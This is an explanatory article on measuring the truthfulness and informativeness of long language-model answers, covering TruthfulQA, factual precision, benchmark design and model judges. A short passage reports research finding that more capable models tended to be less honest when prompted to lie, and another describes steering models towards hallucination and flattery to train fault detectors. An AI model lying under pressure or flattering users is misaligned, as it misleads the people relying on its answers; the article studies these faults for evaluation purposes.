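# Evaluating the truthfulness and informativeness of long answers written by language models

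## What it means for an answer to be truthful and informative

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to answer questions about subjects such as health, law and history. Their answers often run to several sentences or pages, and an answer that long makes many separate claims, some of which can be true and others false. An answer can also contain no false claims and still fail to tell readers what they asked. Evaluators therefore measure both an answer's truthfulness, which depends on whether it asserts anything false, and its informativeness, which depends on how fully it answers the question. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives working definitions of both words and builds a test around them. The test uses short answers, but the same two ideas apply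 to long ones.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The software then picks a token on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

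P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A token's probability measures how likely the token is to come next in the text, not how likely the finished sentence is to be true. Lin and colleagues asked the largest version of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, what happens if you smash a mirror, and it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. This superstition is common in written text, so the answer is a probable continuation even though it is false.

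The model arrives at these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, which are successive stages of computation. For each token, every layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A layer keeps the hidden state it receives and adds two updates to it. One comes from an attention block, which gathers information from the current and earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward block, which processes each token by itself. With h for the hidden state of one token and ℓ for the number of the layer:

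h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The model turns its final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

A model with 32 layers produces 6,400 hidden states for a text of 200 tokens, one for each token at each layer. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, use the hidden states of all tokens at all layers to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A more common approach is to use the hidden states at one layer to train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property such as falsehood. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, report that probes can sometimes recover facts from a model that does not reliably state them, so hidden states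 may contain evidence about an answer that is not in its text.

### The two definitions

Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. They count a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, a strict standard close to that of a scientific article or Wikipedia. "Libras have friendly personalities" is false by this standard, regardless of what astrologers believe. A model that replies "No comment" is truthful because it asserts nothing, even if it in some sense "knows" the answer. Answers that express doubt or make a true but irrelevant statement are also truthful. A model could therefore be perfectly truthful but useless if it replied "No comment" to every question.

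For that reason, raters also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised. They gave each answer one of 13 labels for truth and one of 12 for information, and each label carried a fixed score between 0 and 1. An answer counted as truthful if its truth score was at least 0.5, and as informative if its information score was at least 0.5. "No comment" scored 1.0 for truth but only 0.1 for information, unless nobody could have answered the question, in which case it scored 1.0 for both.

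The raters judged how informative an answer was separately from its truth. The false reply "Watermelon seeds are poisonous" scored 0.7 for informativeness because it partly answered the question of what happens if you swallow them. This separation is useful because it identifies answers that are both false and informative, which Lin and colleagues regard as more likely to deceive, though in everyday usage a false statement would not be called informative.

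An answer can meet even the strict definition and still mislead through its choice of facts, which is easy to do in a long answer. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls the avoidance of false statements narrow truthfulness. A broadly truthful system would also avoid misleading people with true statements, speak clearly and informatively, and be open about the limits of its knowledge. Evans and colleagues preferred the narrow version as a standard because the broad one is too vague to specify precisely.

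### The comparison with precision and recall

Lin and colleagues describe truthfulness and informativeness as "loosely analogous to precision and recall", two measures from information retrieval. Suppose a library owns ten books on a subject, and a librarian retrieves five books, four of which are on the subject. Precision is the share of the retrieved books that are on the subject, 4/5 or 80%. Recall is the share of the ten relevant books that the librarian found, 4/10 or 40%. With claims in place of books, precision falls when an answer includes a false claim, and recall falls when it leaves out a claim it should contain. A writer who says very little can have high precision but low recall, so an evaluator needs to measure both.

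Evans and colleagues draw a similar comparison with logic. Making a system's statements more likely to be true corresponds to soundness, and making it more likely to state any given truth when asked corresponds to completeness.

The analogy with precision and recall is loose, and the differences matter for long answers. Under the strict definition of truthfulness, one false claim makes an answer of fifty claims untruthful, but only lowers its precision to 98%. A refusal counts as fully truthful, but its precision is undefined because it makes no claims. Recall requires a list of the facts that an answer should contain, and TruthfulQA's raters worked without one, using labels such as "full answer" and "sidestep". A false claim can also raise an answer's informativeness score without raising its recall.

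### The TruthfulQA benchmark

TruthfulQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, and the median question is nine words long. Its authors wrote the questions to draw out imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model is likely to produce because they are likely in its training text. They first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without trying them on the model.

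TruthfulQA tested whether misconceptions, rather than odd phrasing, caused the failures by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 answered that fortune cookies originated in China, which TruthfulQA marks as false, but it correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. The largest models generally did well on these control questions, which supports the view that misconceptions caused the failures, though it does not exclude subtler weaknesses in how the models handle meaning.

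The researchers judged all the answers themselves, without seeing which model had written each one. For comparison, one person with internet access answered 250 randomly chosen questions, with a suggested time of two minutes for each. The table gives the results in percent. The version of GPT-3 shown has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns, and UnifiedQA, which its developers had tuned for question answering, has 60 million.

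| Source of the answers | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94 | 93 | 87 |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58 | 63 | 21 |
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20 | 98 | 18 |
| UnifiedQA | 58 | 49 | 8 |

The best model was GPT-3 with the "helpful" prompt, which instructed it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. This instruction nearly tripled the share of true answers, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only three points. Almost all of the gain in true answers came from answers that contained little or no information. UnifiedQA matched the best model on truth but fell far behind it on the share of answers that were both true and informative. The best model's answers were false and informative 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the human participant.

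The human figures come from a single person, and Lin and colleagues estimate that readers of their instructions would disagree with 2% to 6% of their markings. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but such disagreement is far too small to explain the gap between 21% and 87%.

In 2021, the larger models in a family were generally less truthful than the smaller ones. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *The MASK Benchmark* that even larger models have since reversed this trend, and that most leading models score high on truthfulness benchmarks. However, TruthfulQA leaves long answers largely untested, since Lin and colleagues state that it does not cover long-form writing such as news articles.

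### Honesty and faithfulness

A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. A model that repeats a myth it has absorbed is honest in Evans and colleagues' sense, but not truthful. Ren and colleagues took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. Across 27 models, they found that those trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to be less honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

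Faithfulness is an answer's consistency with a source that the user supplies, such as a document to summarise. Under the definition in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), the source does not have to be right. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the answer gives 1998, so the answer is factually correct but unfaithful. Writers use "hallucination" for both unfaithful and factually incorrect answers, and *HalluLens* (2025) criticises earlier surveys for conflating hallucination with factual error.

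### What an evaluator can score

Suppose someone asks why Paris kept the Eiffel Tower after its original permit ran out, and a model answers: "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the World's Fair of 1889, under a permit that let it stand for twenty years. It was the tallest structure in the world until the Empire State Building overtook it in 1931."

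The answer makes about six claims, and five of them are true. The claim about the Empire State Building is false, because the Chrysler Building had already passed the Eiffel Tower in 1930. The answer also doesn't explain why the city kept the tower, which had become valuable as an antenna for wireless telegraphy. The answer is untruthful under the strict definition. On TruthfulQA's scale, however, two raters who agreed on every fact could score it on opposite sides of the cut-off, if one chose "mostly true" (0.9) and the other "mixed true/false" (0.1). Its informativeness score is just as unstable, because a rater could label it a "related answer", which scores 0.5 and passes, or a "sidestep", which scores 0.2 and fails.

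An evaluator can score a choice among given answers, the whole written answer, or each claim within it. To score a choice, the evaluator supplies several candidate answers and checks which one the model ranks highest, for instance by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice version, and Damirchi and colleagues also compare sets of candidate answers, using the model's hidden states. For a question about the Eiffel Tower, the candidates might include the antenna and a popular but wrong explanation. This method makes marking easy, but it does not show what the model would have written without the candidates.

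Human experts are the gold standard for judging a whole answer as written, according to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), but they are slow and expensive. Many evaluators therefore use a model judge, a language model instructed to evaluate another model's answer. Lin and colleagues trained two such judges for their own benchmark. A judge can output a score, a label, a ranking, a preference between two answers or a written reason, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* compared 37 models with five judging prompt designs and found that the most effective prompt depends heavily on the model.

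Scoring each claim separates the false statement about the Empire State Building from the five true ones. The share of claims that are true, here 5/6 or about 83%, is called factual precision. It would be the same if the answer had also left out the permit and given another true detail instead. To detect that the antenna is missing from the answer, the evaluator needs a separate account of what a good answer should contain.

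## Choosing the test: fixed choices or written answers

An evaluator must first decide whether the model will choose among prewritten answers or write its own. The same model can score very differently in the two formats.

### How evaluators score fixed choices

TruthfulQA has two multiple-choice scores, called MC1 and MC2. For both, the software places each candidate answer after the question and computes the probability that the model assigns to it. MC1 uses one true answer and several false ones, and the model gets the question right if the true answer is the most probable. MC2 uses several true answers as well as several false ones, and the score is the true answers' share of the total probability:

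MC2 = (sum of the probabilities of the true answers) / (sum of the probabilities of all the answers)

Suppose the question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A model assigns probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 to two true answers, 0.04 to seven years of bad luck, and 0.01 to another false answer. If MC1 includes only the more probable of the two true answers, the model gets the question wrong, because it assigns a higher probability to seven years of bad luck. Its MC2 score is 0.05/0.10, or 50%.

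Once someone has written and labelled the candidates, neither score needs a human rater or a model judge. The labels are also unambiguous, which matters to researchers training a classifier on them. Damirchi and colleagues give this as their reason for developing their hidden-state method on choice benchmarks, and they leave model-generated reasoning to future work.

The result still depends on how the evaluator turns probabilities into a choice. Long answers tend to have lower total probabilities than short ones because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. For example, a three-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.125, whereas a ten-token answer with a probability of 0.7 per token has a total of about 0.028. The short answer scores higher on total probability, but the long answer scores higher if the evaluator averages the log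 probabilities over the tokens, which is a common way to correct for length.

The scoring method can greatly affect results. Damirchi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, on CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday situations. When the prompt included solved examples, the model's score fell from 82.0% to 44.5% under normalised log-likelihood, a scoring method of the kind just described. Without the examples, it fell from 81.7% to 26.1%, which is about what guessing among four options would achieve. The model apparently saw all the options together in the higher-scoring set-up, so the set-ups may have differed in more than how the score was calculated. Across nine benchmarks, the average without examples fell from 67.9% to 59.8%, almost entirely because of CosmosQA and one other benchmark.

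The options can also reveal the answer. TruthfulQA's false options often resemble one another because they are variations on the same misconception, so a model can sometimes find the true option by picking the odd one out, without reading the question. A 2025 update to TruthfulQA removes this clue by giving just two options per question, one true and one false. Models scored similarly on the old and new versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on the clue.

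### What a choice leaves out

When someone asks a chatbot for a biography, the model has to select the facts, recall them and decide when to stop, with no versions to choose from. A fixed-choice test would credit a model for ranking the true reason why Paris kept the Eiffel Tower above a false one, even if the model never mentioned that reason when writing its own answer.

A written answer can also mix true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies into separate claims and found that a reliable source supported only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. They consider a single right-or-wrong verdict inadequate for such text because it would not distinguish a biography with one wrong date from one that is mostly invented.

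There is also no complete answer key for written answers. According to *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), the biggest challenge in evaluating open-ended text is finding the relevant facts among everything known about the world. The researchers simplified the task by using only Wikipedia as evidence. They also had to pick out the passages that contained facts to check, since a model can write opinions or small talk such as "I like eating apples!" Fixed choices avoid both problems because someone has already decided which statements to check and whether they are true.

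Finally, a model that writes a long answer builds on its own text, so a false claim near the start could lead to others. For example, if a model gives a chemist the wrong profession, it might then invent a career to match. This cannot happen when the model scores short, ready-made answers separately.

### Comparisons between the two formats

In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with both multiple-choice and written answers on two question sets. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was 80.7% with multiple choice but 49.6% when it wrote its answers. The gap was much smaller on SciQ, a set of science questions, where it scored 77.5% with multiple choice and 71.2% in writing. A multiple-choice score is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model will do when it writes its answers, and the size of the gap varies with the questions.

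Some of the gap on TruthfulQA may come from how the answers were scored. Cho and colleagues give a weight of 0.6 to a model judge's verdict and a combined weight of 0.4 to two measures of how closely the wording matches a reference answer. A true answer in unexpected words loses marks on the wording measures, whereas a correct choice can match the reference exactly. If the reported accuracies depend on this combined score, they exaggerate the difference in truthfulness. The questions also have short answers, so the comparison leaves out the additional problems of long ones.

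Research on steering gives examples of failures that occur only in written text. Steering means changing a model's hidden states while it generates, in order to change what it writes. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, point out that researchers had mostly tested it with multiple-choice questions and simple tasks, so they tested it on summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. For each property, such as positive sentiment, they took 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property and recorded the model's hidden states at the end of each text. The average difference between the two groups gave them a steering vector s, which they added to the hidden state h during generation, multiplied by a chosen strength λ:

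h → h + λs

Steering worked well at moderate strengths. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. However, text quality fell substantially in all 13 models at strengths above 2. The models first invented facts that suited the steered property, then repeated words associated with it. Invented facts were more common when Braun and colleagues steered sentiment than when they steered readability, and larger models were more robust. A multiple-choice test would have missed the invented facts because the models would not have written any.

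In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards faults such as hallucination and flattery, and had them write answers of 256 tokens. Most earlier studies had used answers shorter than 128 tokens. In a multiple-choice test, success is how often the model picks the target option. For written answers, Deshpande and colleagues used a model judge to rate how strongly the fault appeared, and they also measured coherence and variety. When they steered the smaller model more strongly towards unfaithful answers, the fault became more pronounced, but the text became less coherent and less varied.

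They then used the steered answers to train classifiers that detect such faults. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations produced answers that trained better classifiers than prompted answers did. A combined measure of success, coherence and variety predicted the classifiers' performance more consistently than success and coherence alone. Both steering studies identify problems that a matched multiple-choice test would miss, but neither ran such a test, so they don't measure any gap between the formats.

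### How accuracy changes with position in the answer

In a long answer, the first few sentences can be more accurate than the rest. In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) divided the sentences of each biography into fifths by position and calculated the share of supported claims in each fifth. In biographies that people had checked, ChatGPT made more unsupported claims in later sentences. When the researchers used an automatic checker, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and two Mistral models were also generally most accurate at the beginning.

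For the two Mistral models, the share of supported claims changed little, but the number of unsupported claims rose considerably towards the end, which can happen if later sentences contain more claims in total. Comparisons between the models are less reliable because Tu and colleagues removed answers containing a statement that the model lacked enough information. They removed 42% of the answers from Claude 3 Opus but only 0.4% from Mixtral 8x7B, one of the Mistral models, so the remaining biographies do not cover the same people.

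They also examined whether models know less about the claims they make later. They turned each claim into a question with a proposed answer, and asked the model whether the answer was true, false or "none of the above". Let K be the share of supported claims that the model judges correct, and U the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect. If the model judges the right proportion of its claims to be correct overall, its factual precision F satisfies:

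F = K × F + (1 − U) × (1 − F), so F = (1 − U) / (2 − U − K)

For example, if K is 0.9 and U is 0.5, F is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The estimate closely matched the human labels for ChatGPT at each position. For the more advanced models, K and U changed little between the start and end of an answer, even as unsupported claims increased. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fails if a model is overconfident. It also gives a lower estimate for a model that recognises more of its errors, so it is a poor substitute for checking the claims.

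In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested possible causes of the decline in factual precision as answers get longer. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

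To test whether early errors cause later ones, they put a false detail, such as a wrong date of birth, into the opening sentence of each biography and let the model continue. The table gives factual precision in percent.

| Opening sentence | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 97.08 | 92.01 | 90.79 |
| With a false detail added | 82.95 | 91.50 | 91.17 |

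The added error had almost no effect on the rest of the answer. In ordinary biographies, a claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, but the correlation was only about 0.1 and disappeared beyond the next claim. This is good evidence that errors don't generally build up in these biographies. However, a wrong date of birth has little bearing on later claims. A false profession could lead to more errors, and the averages don't show such cases separately.

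Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the amount of preceding text affects precision. They asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on another topic, and varied the length of the first section. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92.5% whether the first section had 100 words or about 400.

They conclude that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. GPT-4o was less accurate when it wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life than when it split 400 words between two parts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. The results fit this explanation, but they do not directly measure what the model has learned. Part of the decline could also come from the checking, because obscure facts are harder to find online and the checker counted unsupported claims as errors.

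A lack of knowledge also probably isn't the whole explanation. When Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant passages from Wikipedia, the models made far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose later in the answer. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found a similar pattern in summaries, where the source document supplies all the facts. They divided each summary into five equal parts and measured how well the document supported each part, which tests faithfulness rather than truth. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last.

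This decline does not always occur. Mistral 7B's scores often stayed level or rose, for instance from 0.73 to 0.83 on texts of 3,000 tokens. Scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, so summarising does not inherently cause the decline. Yang and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their own text and less to the source as they write, but their evidence is a correlation across a few models. In another test, dividing the document into chunks, summarising each one and merging the summaries raised the score of the last part from 0.64 to 0.75.

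Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the decline may be larger or smaller in current models. An evaluator can avoid overestimating precision by checking claims from the whole answer. In the GPT-4o biographies, precision was 97% in the first sentence and about six points lower in the remaining sentences.

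### Choosing the questions

The questions affect the result as much as the format does. *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongFact, a widely used set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers about specific concepts or objects. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which cover 38 topics. Wei and colleagues tested 13 models with SAFE, an automatic checker that searches the web for evidence, and found that larger models generally did better. LongFact++ is a later, larger version of the set.

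Having a model write the prompts takes little work, but some of them are faulty. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a LongFact prompt about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, almost three centuries before the United States existed. Another prompt is about a person too obscure for anyone to answer it reliably. Others are very easy, such as a request for an overview of the International Monetary Fund, which a model with access to Wikipedia could answer by copying the introduction to its article.

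Questions from real users can be closer to what people want to know, but they are often difficult to mark. FactBench, a 2024 benchmark of real users' prompts, draws on existing datasets and filters them automatically. Its hard prompts include a question about the strongest countries in a computer game, which is a matter of opinion, and a request for the latest 50 versions of the Linux kernel, whose correct answer keeps changing. Chen and colleagues estimate from words such as "best" and "top" that 16% of the hard prompts ask for opinions. If a checker finds no evidence for an opinion, precision falls even though the model has made no factual error.

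Developers also use questions based on real conversations when they test models for system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Outsiders usually cannot repeat these tests because the conversations are private. Anyone comparing two developers' figures therefore needs to check whether both used the same questions, access to web search and definition of an error.

FACTORY is a set of 10,156 prompts that people have checked. Chen and colleagues used Wikipedia titles to retrieve passages and had language models write questions from the passages. They discarded questions that the models found unanswerable from the passages, and those that Llama models answered with a factual precision of 60% or more. Human annotators then edited or rejected the remaining prompts, requiring each to be a clear, safe factual question that was answerable from public sources and whose answer was unlikely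 to change. A typical prompt is about the challenges that the football coach Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons at Cape Town City, and about the team's results in league and cup competitions.

Human annotators checked 100 sentences per benchmark from each of six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models received 20 retrieved passages with each prompt. Most models had a factual precision above 90% on LongFact, about 85% on FactBench's hard prompts and about 75% on FACTORY. On a hard subset of 421 FACTORY prompts, precision was about 60%.

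These results show that a model that scores 90% on LongFact can score lower on more specific questions. They do not show how often models make errors in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts on which models did badly. They chose the hard subset using Claude and GPT models, whose precision on it was around 50%, so the subset is also less suitable for comparing those models with others. A precision of 60% means that annotators could not find support online for 40% of the claims, some of which may have been true but poorly documented. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the developers have since released newer ones.

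To find out why the hard prompts were difficult, Chen and colleagues replaced 100 of them with general questions about the names each contained. The McCarthy prompt, for example, would become separate questions about the coach and the club. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time without retrieved passages, had higher precision on the general questions, but these were still harder for the models than earlier benchmarks. The models therefore lacked some basic knowledge of the subjects, and having to give specific, connected details made the task harder still.

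### What changes when the prompt asks for many details

For all three benchmarks, Chen and colleagues instructed the models to include "as many specific details and examples as possible", such as names, numbers, places and dates. Without such an instruction, a model can achieve high precision by stating only a few safe facts. Models also differ in how much they write by default. In the biographies that Tu and colleagues collected with a plain request, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 67.5 claims and Claude 3 Opus averaged 41.0, so a comparison of their precision partly reflects how much each model included.

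The instruction reduces this problem but changes what the test measures. Suppose a model can make ten claims about familiar facts, each with a 98% chance of being correct, and 20 about less familiar facts, each with an 80% chance. If it makes only the first ten, its average precision is 98%. If it makes all 30, an average of 25.8 are correct and precision falls to 86%. The longer answer contains 16 more true claims on average, but also four more false ones. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so the drop in precision comes entirely from the request for more facts.

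A test with this instruction therefore measures how reliable a model is when pressed for details. This suits an evaluator who wants to expose errors or collect many names and dates to check. It is less useful for estimating how often users encounter false claims, since most people do not ask for as many details as possible. For that purpose, an evaluator would do better to keep users' own wording and report the number of claims alongside their precision.

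Evaluators can also request a fixed length, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This makes precision easier to compare, provided the models follow the instruction. If two answers each make 50 claims, precisions of 90% and 60% mean 45 and 30 supported claims. Chen and colleagues add that if two answers are equally long and should contain the same number of facts, lower precision implies lower recall. That inference fails if some of the supported claims are irrelevant.

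## Giving the whole answer one verdict

The simplest way to score a written answer is to have a judge, either a person or a model, read it with the question and label the whole answer as true or false and as informative or uninformative. The evaluator then reports the percentage of answers that received each label. This method takes little work because an answer with fifty claims needs only two labels, the same as an answer with one claim. However, the results depend heavily on the judge's instructions and the answer's length.

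### How TruthfulQA automated the verdict

TruthfulQA's raters labelled whole answers in this way, and Lin and colleagues trained a model judge, GPT-judge, to predict the raters' verdicts on truth. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, meaning that they trained it further on examples of the new task. Each example had a question, an answer and the label "true" or "false". About 6,900 examples used reference answers that the researchers had written for the benchmark, and about 15,500 used models' answers that people had labelled. GPT-judge's score for a new answer is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is true. Lin and colleagues trained a second judge, GPT-info, in the same way to predict whether an answer is informative.

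TruthfulQA tested GPT-judge on unfamiliar models by leaving one family of models out of the training data and comparing the judge's labels for that family with human labels. It reports 90–96% agreement, which matches the results for the largest model in each family. Across all models and prompts, agreement ranged from 79.8% to 96.2%. The test covered new models but not new questions, since every TruthfulQA question was in the training data. GPT-judge was not meant for other benchmarks.

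GPT-judge agreed with the raters least often, 79.8% of the time, on answers from GPT-3 with a "long-form" prompt that presented the answer as part of a blog post. The raters marked 64.3% of these answers false, so GPT-judge did better than it would have by labelling them all false. GPT-info agreed with the raters on 86.2% of the long-form answers, less than the 87.0% it would have reached by labelling them all informative. GPT-judge agreed with the raters on 89.5% of the human participant's answers, less than the 94% it would have reached by labelling them all true.

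Lin and colleagues found that GPT-judge did poorly on answers of several sentences, which were less common in its training data. One answer gave the monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, then said this was a joke and named the Atlantic salmon. GPT-judge marked it false. It also marked false an answer about swallowing powdered glass that correctly distinguished small particles from large ones. The judges tended to misclassify qualified answers, mixtures of true and false statements, and answers with a lot of detail, and they had a strong bias towards labelling longer answers informative. Long answers often have these features, so the headline agreement is weak evidence of how well such a judge would handle them.

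A judge's errors can also partly cancel out in the total. GPT-judge disagreed with the raters on about one long-form answer in five, but it labelled 40.5% of the answers true, close to the raters' 35.7%.

### How the method aged

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. On TruthfulQA, they used GPT-judge to score ordinary GPT-3 models, but used human raters for WebGPT because its answers were too different from GPT-judge's training data. They also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end. The best WebGPT model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time.

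The cut made the answers more like the short ones that TruthfulQA was designed for, but raters saw only the first fifty tokens of each answer, so the scores don't reflect any false claims or useful details that came later. The cut also accidentally left about 3% of the answers empty, and these counted as truthful but uninformative.

OpenAI later withdrew the original GPT-3 models, including the one behind GPT-judge and GPT-info. Researchers working on steering then prompted newer, general-purpose models to judge answers instead of training a judge. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) and *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used different versions of GPT-4, and *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 mini. The three papers also used different rubrics for assigning the labels.

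| Rubric | What counts as true | What counts as informative |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA's human raters | The answer avoids asserting anything false | The answer is potentially relevant to the question |
| Yin and colleagues | The answer avoids false facts and common myths, with reference answers as a guide | The answer is relevant and helpful, with a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | The answer is closer to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones | The judge says yes after reading seven labelled examples |
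| Zhan and colleagues | The answer contains no significant false claim | The answer gives substantial, concrete and relevant detail |

Suppose a model is asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and replies, "No, that's false." TruthfulQA's raters would probably treat this as a short answer and score it 0.9 for informativeness. Zhan and colleagues' prompt uses the same words as an example of an uninformative answer, because a correction must include a brief explanation to count as informative. But under their rubric, a refusal can count as informative if it explains why the matter is uncertain and what evidence would be needed, whereas "I have no comment" scores only 0.1 on TruthfulQA if the question is answerable.

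The rubrics for truth can also disagree. If a model correctly says that cracking your knuckles is harmless but invents a study to support this, its answer could pass under Wang and colleagues' rubric because it is still closer to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones. Zhan and colleagues, however, tell their judge to mark an answer false if it cites a fabricated source.

A small mistake in the judge's instructions can make a label hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues tell their judge to treat "I have no comment" as uninformative "if the question is unanswerable, i.e. you know the answer", a condition that contradicts itself. Two examples in the prompt show the intended rule, but readers cannot tell from the final percentages whether the judge followed the examples or the contradictory sentence.

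### What can be compared across papers

Wang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA without steering it, and report that 49.4% of its answers were true and 90.2% were informative. Zhan and colleagues also tested the unsteered model on TruthfulQA, but report that 33.3% of its answers were true and 5.3% were informative.

The rubrics probably account for much of the gap in informativeness. Wang and colleagues told the model to answer concisely, and their judge rated brief answers such as "Spanking" as informative, while Zhan and colleagues' judge required substantial detail. But the judge models also differed, and so did something else in the set-up, because the same model's MC2 score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, was 49.5% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 43.4% in Zhan and colleagues'. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes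 from the rubrics alone.

A method's effect can also differ across papers. Both groups tested Inference-Time Intervention, a steering method that adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. It raised the share of true answers from 33.3% to 54.6% in Zhan and colleagues' tests, but the share fell slightly, from 49.4% to 48.2%, in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two groups may also have applied the method differently, for instance at different strengths.

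Scores within a paper are comparable if the questions, judge, instructions and answer lengths are the same. To compare methods from different papers, an evaluator should collect the answers and rescore them all with one judge. Each judge that replaces GPT-judge needs its own check against human labels, because GPT-judge's agreement with human raters doesn't show that its replacements agree with them.

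### Multiplying truth by informativeness

All three steering papers combine the two verdicts by multiplying the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones. This product equals the percentage of answers that are both true and informative only if the two labels are statistically independent, meaning that true answers are informative as often as false ones are.

Multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative answers can give the wrong figure for answers that are both. In TruthfulQA, for example, 58% of GPT-3's answers with the "helpful" prompt were true and 63% were informative. The product is 36.5%, but only 21% of the answers were both. Another 42% were false and informative, 37% were true and uninformative, and almost none were both false and uninformative.

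If T is the share of true answers and I is the share of informative ones, the share that are both must lie within these limits:

T + I − 1 ≤ share that are both ≤ the smaller of T and I

The lower limit is zero if T + I is less than one. For the "helpful" prompt, the limits are 21% and 58%, and the actual share was 21%, the lowest possible. The next table applies the same calculation to the other TruthfulQA results, in percent.

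| Source of the answers | True | Informative | Product | Actually both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94 | 93 | 87.4 | 87 |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58 | 63 | 36.5 | 21 |
| UnifiedQA | 58 | 49 | 28.4 | 8 |
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20 | 98 | 19.6 | 18 |

The product can even rank models in the wrong order. It places UnifiedQA above GPT-3 with the default prompt, although GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative more than twice as often. The "helpful" prompt nearly doubled GPT-3's product, but the share of such answers barely changed.

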